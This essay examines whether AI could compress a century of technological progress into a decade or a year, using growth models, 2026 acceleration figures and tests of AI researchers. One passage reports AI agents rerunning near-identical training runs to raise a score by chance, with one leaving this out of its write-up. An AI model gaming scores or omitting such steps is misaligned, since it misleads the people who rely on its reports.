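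The usual defence of these analogies is that people have no better way to grasp deep time. *Cutting Time in slices* (Ferretti, Balini and colleagues, 2026), a history of how geologists learned to divide up the past, quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that deep time is too alien to understand except through metaphor. Resnick and colleagues accept that analogies can mislead. They recommend that teachers say they are using an analogy, point out where it fails, move through intermediate scales and give students several chances to practise.

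This reply works reasonably well for errors of scale. The experiments support using intermediate steps, though these only partly corrected the errors, and the experiments did not separately test whether pointing out the mismatch helps. Finkelman's objection also has less force against a line on paper, because the learner compares lengths and does not have to imagine how long anything felt. Bjornerud's first two complaints are about the moral people draw from the picture, so better arithmetic would not resolve them.

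Both objections apply differently to an acceleration thought experiment. Finkelman's may be stronger, because the reader has to imagine living through the fast decade, and nobody knows whether ten times as many events would feel ten times as hectic. But the argument about decisions doesn't depend on that feeling, only on the number of waking hours available per year of progress. Bjornerud's complaint about midnight applies better than her other complaints, because a one-year century that ends with ChatGPT at Christmas stops just where the forecast about AI begins.

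### Growth that keeps getting faster

People also misjudge processes that speed up. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1970 to 1974, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value in 1979. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer should be roughly 21,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to estimate less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

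The compressed calendars in this debate avoid the problem by using a constant acceleration factor, so every year of the decade brings the same amount of progress. If AI did produce such a decade, the pace would probably rise during it. If progress began at the old rate and its pace grew steadily by about 44% a year, ten years would still bring a century of progress, but the first five would bring only 14 years of it and the tenth alone would bring 31.

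This matters for anyone who hopes to wait and see before reacting. Halfway through the decade, technology would have advanced at an average of just under three times its usual pace. If people extrapolate as badly as they did from the pollution index, they would expect far less than the 86 years of progress still to come. Assuming a constant factor overstates the pace of change in the early years and understates it in the late ones.

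### A vivid picture and a forecast

The errors found in geology should be less serious for AI because the ratios are much smaller. A factor of 10 is about the size of the step from American history to recorded history in the table of timelines, and a factor of 100 is about two such steps. Resnick cites research showing that second-graders can place numbers up to one hundred in proportion on a line. An adult who hears that six years of war would shrink to seven months, or to three weeks, is unlikely to misjudge those lengths nearly as badly as people misjudge geological time.

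A more serious risk is that people will take the picture as evidence that the speed-up is coming. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reported that people then thought the outcome they had imagined was more likely, though they had learned nothing new about either candidate. Similarly, picturing the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours gives a reader no evidence about whether AI will accelerate research.

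This effect would be harmless in a geology class, where a student who finds the timeline convincing ends up believing something true. The forecast about AI, however, might be false, and the hundredfold version makes a better story than the tenfold one but is much harder to justify.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether compressed calendars change people's views on AI policy. The closest evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020), by Joris Lammers and colleagues, found that Americans tended to see the virus as spreading in a straight line. Telling people to avoid this mistake raised both their estimates of the virus's growth and their support for social distancing. But the epidemic was already under way, whereas a compressed calendar about AI concerns an acceleration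 that may not happen.

An experiment using a forecast about AI could separate the two effects fairly easily. Researchers would give one group the forecast in plain numbers and another the same forecast with a compressed calendar, then ask both groups how likely the acceleration was and what governments should do if it came. If the calendar only made the consequences clearer, the groups' answers would differ only on the second question.

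## What counts as a year of progress

A forecast of tenfold acceleration means little until the forecaster says what they are measuring and which earlier years they are comparing it with. Both choices matter because economists and historians measure technological change in several ways and disagree even about whether progress has been speeding up or slowing down.

### Income and productivity

The most familiar measure of progress is income per person, meaning the value of everything a country produces in a year, corrected for inflation and divided by its population. Records of it go back a long way, but it also rises when people work longer hours or build more factories of the old kind. To isolate technology, economists usually prefer total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3%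 and hours worked by 1%. If a third of income goes to capital and two thirds to labour, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.67, which leaves about 1.33 for TFP. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management and any errors in the other figures.

Both measures rely on prices, which are a poor guide to the value of new goods. The economist William Nordhaus showed this in the 1990s with the history of lighting. Conventional price indexes track the cost of lamps and fuel rather than the cost of the light they produce, and Nordhaus estimated that the indexes had missed a roughly thousandfold fall in the price of light since 1800. A measure specific to one field, such as the cost of a given amount of light or the number of transistors on a chip, avoids this problem but describes only that field.

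In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon used both statistics and details of daily life to argue that the century from 1870 to 1970 changed American life more than the decades since. In 1870 most households carried water in and waste out, and nobody had electric light at home. By 1940 most city homes had running water, a sewer connection and electricity. Many of these changes could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, and airliners today fly no faster. Gordon argued that progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information processing.

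If a year of progress means the amount made in an average year between 1920 and 1970, his growth rates can be used to estimate how many years of progress occurred in the 44 years from 1970 to 2014.

| Measure (United States) | Growth a year, 1920–1970 | Growth a year, 1970–2014 | Years of progress in those 44 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 2.41% | 1.77% | 32 |
| Output per hour worked | 2.82% | 1.62% | 25 |
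| Total factor productivity | 1.89% | about 0.65% | 15 |

All three estimates show a slowdown, but the largest is twice the smallest. Computing shows no such slowdown. An advanced chip held about 2,300 transistors in 1971 and several billion in 2014, and no earlier period had comparable growth.

Gordon's critics reply, correctly, that the statistics leave out the value of free digital services. But the economist Chad Syverson found in 2017 that estimates of that value fell far short of the output lost in the slowdown after 2004. The statistics also left out much of the value of older inventions. Gordon points out that they never properly counted the benefits of indoor plumbing or of the steep fall in infant deaths.

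On his figures, the meaning of "a century in a decade" depends on which period's growth rate is used. A hundred years of TFP growth at the 1920–1970 rate multiplies the output from given labour and capital by 6.5, while a hundred years at the later rate does not quite double it. Fitting the first century into ten years would require TFP to grow by about 21% a year, and fitting in the second would require about 7%. Each is a tenfold speedup over its own historical rate, but the first is a 29-fold speedup over the later rate.

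### Counting milestones

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil believes that progress has been speeding up all along. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he predicted that the twenty-first century would hold about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. One can reproduce his figure by giving each decade the rate it reaches at its end, which is twice the 2000 rate for the first decade and 1,024 times for the tenth:

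10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

(If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800.)

By the same method, the decade that ended in 2000 counts as ten years of progress, the one before it as five, the one before that as two and a half, and the whole twentieth century as only twenty. Kurzweil gave this figure in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected another twenty years of progress by 2014. Repeating the twentieth century within a decade would therefore take an acceleration factor of 2 in his unit, which is less than the factor of almost 3 needed to return to the mid-twentieth-century pace on Gordon's TFP figures.

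Kurzweil supported the doubling partly with fifteen lists of milestones, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Sagan's Cosmic Calendar. In all of them, the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present. When plotted on logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line.

But people remember recent events in more detail, and that alone could produce the line. If important events had always happened at the same rate, and the chance of one getting onto a list were inversely proportional to its age, an event from 1,000 years ago would be a tenth as likely to appear as one from 100 years ago. The list would then have as many entries between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago as between 100 and 200 years ago, so the gap between neighbouring entries would grow in proportion to their age. These entries would also form a straight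 line on Kurzweil's scales, even though important events had not become more frequent.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2006 that his own list of turning points, which also seemed to converge on the near future, might reflect a tendency to remember the recent past best. In the same year the writer Kevin Kelly noted that a chart of this kind shows a climax "now" whenever someone draws it, because it counts time back from the present. Using fifteen lists does not correct for the memory bias if all their compilers share it.

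The twentieth century was clearly more inventive than the Stone Age, so part of the crowding of milestones in recent times must be real, but a list can't show how large that part is. Its compiler also has to decide whether to count the internet as one milestone or fifty, and whether to adjust for the number of people alive to invent things. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner divided the events in a published chronology of science and technology by the world's population, and found that innovation per person had peaked in 1873.

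### Seventy times as fast, in mathematics

Mathematics offers better milestones because mathematicians often name a problem long before anyone solves it. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved many of these problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in those six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The solved problems included the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved with the company's internal models.

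These counts are enough for a rough acceleration factor. "More than 1992 to 2025 combined" means that those 34 years brought at most 31 solutions:

earlier rate: at most 31 ÷ 34 = 0.91 problems a year

2026 rate: 32 ÷ 0.5 = 64 problems a year

acceleration factor: 64 ÷ 0.91 = about 70, or more

By this measure, half a year contained at least 35 years of progress, not far from the pace of a century in a year. The speedup again depends on the baseline, and is a factor of 16 when compared with the best single year before 2026, in which mathematicians resolved four of the problems.

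At most 68 of the 100 problems on this list can still be open. At 64 a year, they would all be solved within about thirteen months, and measuring progress after that would require new problems. Ranking by mentions may also favour problems that stayed open for a long time, since papers had longer to discuss them. This would make the earlier decades look less productive than they were.

A count of solutions also reveals little about how the effort was spent. On 6 October the AI company OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, which had taken an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company had tried about 4,000, so the model succeeded with roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The count depends heavily on whether special cases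 are included. On the same day, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking in which AI models judge importance, listed 243 of its 500 problems as open with some cases solved, all of which a tally of full solutions would leave out.

The recorded dates of advances are also less reliable than they seem. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier and nobody had noticed.

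The count leaves out what people do with a theorem after it is proved, which is the most serious gap for an argument about technology. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. He expects practical uses to follow once human mathematicians have absorbed the new ideas, unless people leave that task to AI as well. The 35 years of progress are a count of answers, which mathematicians have not yet had 35 years to understand, teach or build on.

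A different measure of the same field gives a much smaller factor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected figures on many kinds of discovery in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, researchers posted 743 new papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, about twice the 2025 monthly average of 368. METR's survey, published in August, concluded only that mathematics had sped up "somewhat". Across five well-known lists of open problems, it found three problems that had been solved with AI that year.

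### Seven times as fast, in pretraining

The second acceleration concerns the AI models themselves. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave a probability of one half to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. For a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39. Developers average the loss over a long text that the model did not see in training. This average is the natural logarithm of the *perplexity*, which expresses the same result on a different scale. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

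In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. All the models were tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The nine months to November therefore brought as much progress as a little over five years at the old rate.

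But the old rate was unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, but nearly all of the improvement came after pretraining, when developers reward a model for good answers (reinforcement learning). A factor calculated from the old rate therefore compares the current pace of pretraining improvement with a period when it had nearly stalled.

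In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this may be the whole explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly delayed progress. Spreading the fall since February over those two years as well gives about 0.043 a year, or twice the old rate instead of seven times. gw offers the explanation only as a default against which to compare others, but even this rough calculation shows how much the factor depends on where the slow period ends.

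The measurements are also open to doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which can change the scores, and the test used only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Even a perfectly measured loss would leave out a large part of AI progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much loss leaves out for models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, a measure of loss, newer ones still scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines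 many tests into one score. Their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, so loss would have missed about half of the improvement.

The sudden acceleration of 2026 does not appear on this index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes how METR tried to explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while this index and another did not break from theirs. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

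The index shows earlier changes of pace. According to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each sped up once, beginning to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and late 2025 respectively. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, also looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in one of them, which was based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. Depending on the measure, AI has recently been improving seven times as fast as before, twice as fast, or at the same speed.

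### What an average hides

METR's survey makes it possible to compare mathematics and pretraining with other fields. Researchers and AI systems have been finding software flaws much faster than before, but the number of flaws attackers are known to exploit has grown far more slowly. An outside tester plays every new version of the chess program Stockfish against the same opponent, and the program keeps gaining about 50 rating points a year.

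| Field | Measure | Earlier rate | Rate in 2026 | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Most-discussed problems resolved | under 1 a year, 1992–2025 | 32 in six months | about 70 |
| Mathematics | New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July | 2 |
| Software security | Flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August | 11 |
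| Software security | Flaws known to be exploited | second half of 2025 | 10% more in the first half of 2026 | 1.1 |
| AI | Pretraining loss at OpenAI | 0.022 a year | 0.156 a year | 7 |
| Chess software | Stockfish's rating | about 50 points a year | no clear change | 1 |

The rows use different base periods, and some of the counts are small. They also cover only public discoveries, and METR thinks it plausible that AI companies are finding better algorithms and keeping them secret. Still, the differences between rows are too large for these limitations alone to explain. Some measures in the survey have not improved. For example, nobody has beaten the record for the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed billion bytes of Wikipedia, since October 2023.

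The plain average of the six factors is about 15, which would mean a century of progress in less than seven years. But five of the six are below that average, and without the first row it drops to 4. Work that drew on all six areas would not go fifteen times as fast either. If a project needed one year of progress at the old rate in each area, one after another, the six years would shrink to about 2.7, a speedup of a little over 2. Most of those 2.7 years would be spent on the two slowest areas.

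TFP is also an average, weighted by each industry's share of the economy. Pure mathematics makes up almost none of the economy, so its acceleration, the most dramatic in the table, would barely change TFP until someone applied the theorems. That weighting is reasonable for measuring how fast people are getting richer, but it makes TFP a poor guide to how soon a government will have to make a hard decision, because a single dangerous invention can force one even if the rest of the economy doesn't change.

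In software security, the most useful measure of progress depends on the decision being made. OpenSSL's maintainers dealt with six reported flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026, about 11 times as many per month. That is the relevant factor when they decide how many people they need to check and repair the code. For an official deciding how many attacks to prepare for, the factor is closer to 1.1, at least until attackers catch up with the reports.

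## The case that AI could supply a century of research

The accelerations measured in 2026 cover a few fields, but the first premise is about technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend that premise by comparing growth rates. The supply of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of research-related thinking that AI systems can do has been growing hundreds of times faster. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort should start to grow at nearly the AI rate, and technological progress should speed up too.

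### From 4% a year to 25-fold

The AI growth rate comes from multiplying several trends. Training a model and running copies of it both use computing power, or *compute*. In early 2025, the compute in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were also cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, so training became more than ten times as effective each year. The cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Developers could therefore run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies of an equally good model each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

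More copies of a model that cannot do research add nothing, so the calculation only matters once AI reaches *parity*, the point at which it adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity likely within two decades and fairly likely within years. Their conservative case for the decade after parity assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and the compute for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. (They later give ten billion, which doesn't fit a fivefold rate.) Their aggressive case assumes the 25-fold rate continues for all ten years.

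Some of these inputs have since risen. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that training efficiency doubles about every four and a half months, which is 6.3-fold growth a year instead of threefold. If the other inputs are unchanged, AI research effort would now grow a little over 50-fold a year. But efficiency is the least certain of the inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain might come from better training data, and much of the rest from a few innovations that help mainly at large scale.

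Models can also do increasingly long tasks. METR measures this by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for 2022, 40 minutes for 2024 and 12 hours for early 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed a doubling every seven months and expected AI to manage many month-long tasks within three to six years. Tadepalli now gives a doubling time of four to seven months, and Chan and colleagues cite some tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. However, the measure is becoming less reliable as horizons lengthen. R&D World reports that one of METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

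### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Extra research effort does not speed up technology in proportion. To allow for this, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a standard equation from growth economics, which can be written as

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, because people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. At that value, a hundred times as much effort brings only about 32 times as much progress.

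The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ were 1, constant research effort would keep technology growing by a constant percentage. The paper's figures imply a value of −1.4, so ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The evidence is an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

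With these values, effort that grows by 4% a year produces steady technological growth:

0.75 × 4% ÷ (1 − φ) = 3% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year

In the paper, an ordinary year of progress means a year's growth in total factor productivity. A century of that growth multiplies technology by about 3.5.

### The effort needed for a century in a decade

To make technology advance ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to keep growing, because each year of the decade uses up ten years' worth of the easier ideas. Ordinary progress requires effort to grow by 4% a year, so the tenfold pace requires 40%:

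21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

This is how MacAskill and Moorhouse arrive at a 600-fold rise, which is somewhat too low. A century of continuous growth at 4% a year multiplies effort by e^4, or about 55. The compressed decade has to match that, but ten annual steps of 40% multiply effort by only 29. Correcting for this gives a rise of nearly 1,200-fold. If effort instead grows smoothly from today's level, without the initial jump, it has to rise about 2.2-fold every year, or 2,700-fold over the decade. They put the rate at about one doubling a year.

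These corrections hardly matter, because even the conservative case gives a ten-million-fold rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would take technology to about 50 times its starting level, or more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the same equation exactly gives about 33 times and 280 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow a further factor of ten for physical experiments and equipment, rounding the total requirement to 10,000-fold, which is a thousandth of the rise in the conservative case.

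### The effort needed for a century in a year

A rearrangement of the equation makes the one-year case easy to work out. The level that technology reaches depends only on its starting point and on R^λ added up over time. If λ is 1, this sum is simply the total number of researcher-years. Over the coming century, effort that grew continuously at 4% would add up to

(e^4 − 1) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 1,340 years of today's effort

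To fit that century into one year, research effort would have to be 1,340 times today's level throughout the year. If λ is 0.5, we add up the square root of effort instead. The total is (e^2 − 1) ÷ 0.02, or about 319, so effort would have to be 319², or about 102,000, times today's level.

| λ | Effort needed throughout the decade | Effort needed throughout the year | Equivalent researchers in the one-year case |
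|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 times today's | 1,340 times today's | 13 billion |
| 0.75 | 254 times | 5,470 times | 55 billion |
| 0.5 | 1,020 times | 102,000 times | 1 trillion |

The last column assumes that the world has about ten million researchers today, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. A few such developers might match all the world's human researchers but would still fall far short of 13 billion.

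The result depends heavily on λ, which economists find hard to estimate. Fitting the same progress into a year instead of a decade takes ten times the research effort if λ is 1 and a hundred times if it is 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that λ is closer to 1 for AI. They cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers arises because the most able people enter research first and later recruits are less productive. Additional copies of an AI model would be no less able than the first.

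The assumed 4% growth matters almost as much. If human research effort stopped growing, the next century would contain only 100 years of today's effort, and a hundredfold rise would be enough to fit it into one year with λ at 1. The value of φ doesn't affect the table, because the table only covers doing the same research sooner, and ideas get harder to find in the ordinary century too.

Sustaining such a pace is harder than reaching it once. If effort grows at a steady rate, the model's acceleration factor approaches that rate divided by 4%, with both rates compounded continuously. The factor approaches about 40 with fivefold annual growth and 80 with 25-fold growth. The conservative case therefore produces nearly three centuries of progress in ten years, but never a full century in a single year. A lasting factor of 100 requires effort to grow 55-fold every year. The updated rate of a little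 over 50-fold is close, but growth would have to continue at that rate for years after parity, unaffected by physical limits.

### Testing AI as a researcher

All of these figures assume that AI effort can fully replace human effort. So far, it can in some kinds of research but not in others.

AI agents have done best when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small AI models, such as deception and a tendency to agree with users' mistakes. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model, looked at its score and tried again. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method.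 The researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents beat the best human method, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Telling agents to start from a human idea did not improve their results. But the agents showed signs of the crowding that lowers λ. Of the methods they proposed for reducing the tendency to agree with users, 98% relied on the same published technique.

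Agents did much worse on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent that also ran on Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and more money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

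The agents managed all the engineering, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' judgement was much weaker. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Still, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

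*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an open-ended research test with a measurable result. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for improving a model after its initial training, then compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of time on specialised processors. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

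Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Sol left this out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper did not fully match it either, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

Together, the tests suggest that AI can replace researchers where it can check its own progress quickly and reliably. The wave of results in mathematics fits this pattern, since a computer can check a proof. AI is much less able to decide which question to pursue or when to abandon an approach. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) likewise reports that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It is unclear how much this slows AI development because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, nobody knows how much of that development depends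 on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores.

AI companies describe more progress. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI made a similar announcement, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, and said that using Sol for this work had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page technical report on the models does not mention Sol's role in training Luna.

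Tadepalli has a model that shows why partial automation would not be enough. It treats research as many tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. On its central estimate of how far one task can make up for another, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could raise research output by no more than

(1 ÷ share of tasks that still need people)^2.56

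Automating half of the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, and automating 90% would raise it at most 370-fold. A 1,340-fold increase would require automating about 94%. If Anthropic's 26% is taken as a share of tasks, the limit is just over twofold. Tadepalli's estimate applies to AI research, so these numbers are only illustrative for science in general. Still, they show how much depends on the last few tasks, which may well include the ones that the agents failed at.

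### The software feedback loop

AI could reach these levels sooner if it improved itself. Better AI systems would find better algorithms, which would produce more and better AI researchers on the same hardware, and these would find still better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a *software feedback loop*. Most technologies that help improve themselves do so very weakly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959. It made research slightly easier, including research on photocopiers, but the effect died out almost immediately.

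Whether the loop sustains itself depends on the *returns to research effort*, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If r is below 1, each improvement enables less research than the next one requires, and progress slows. If r is above 1, progress accelerates until something else limits it.

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if AI did all the research and r stayed at these levels, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

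Tadepalli considers two kinds of return, both of which must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. The return on efficiency, meaning how much research AI does with a given amount of compute on tasks it has already mastered, is about 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return on capability, which reflects the growing share of tasks that AI can do at all, is about 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that accounted for this uncertainty, the loop sustained itself 49% of the time. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

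A self-sustaining loop can still be slow. In a simple version of the model, with all research automated and no crowding, the pace of progress rises tenfold once software efficiency has risen by a factor of 10^(r/(r − 1)). The table shows the results if efficiency initially doubles every four and a half months.

| Returns to research effort (r) | Rise in efficiency needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed |
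|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 130-fold | 1 year |
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1 million-fold | 3 years |
| 1.07 | about 10^15-fold | more than 7 years |

The 10^15-fold rise in the last row is almost certainly impossible. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that today's models use 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. Software might eventually learn more efficiently than the brain, but a rise that large would make it ten billion times as efficient. So at Tadepalli's central estimate, the loop would technically sustain itself but would probably reach a limit before it made AI progress ten times as fast.

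Researchers also disagree about whether the loop would run short of compute for experiments, a limit that Tadepalli's model leaves out. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that there is a good chance a shortage would matter only in the late stages. Epoch AI is less confident, because innovations that work only at large scale may be hard to find with small experiments.

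AI could supply a century of research in a decade without the loop, since the conservative case leaves it out and still exceeds the required effort by a wide margin. Doing so in a year leaves no such margin, because research effort would have to either jump more than a thousandfold at once or grow 55-fold a year. The 25-fold trend of 2025 falls short of that growth rate.

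## Why a decade may compress and a year may not

Progress depends on more than research effort. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei assumed that effort would be abundant and asked what would still limit progress. He imagined millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicted that they would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century".

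Amodei then said he was open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though he admitted that it might sound absurd. But he was "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". These claims seem to contradict each other, because a thousand years of progress in ten years is the same hundredfold acceleration as 100 years in one.

### Delay and output

The two claims are compatible because more researchers finish more work each year (throughput) without necessarily shortening the time each project takes (latency). Suppose a discovery needs five two-month experiments, and researchers can't plan each one until they have the previous result. The experiments take ten months in total.

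| | One team | A thousand teams on different problems |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries after nine months | 0 | 0 |
| Discoveries after one year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Discoveries after ten years | 12 | 12,000 |
| Longest series in ten years in which each discovery builds on the last | 12 | 12 |

Amodei expects progress to involve a fixed delay at the start and a great deal of parallel work. If nothing were finished for two years, and each year after that brought 125 years' worth of progress, the decade would bring a thousand years of progress, but none of it would come in the first year.

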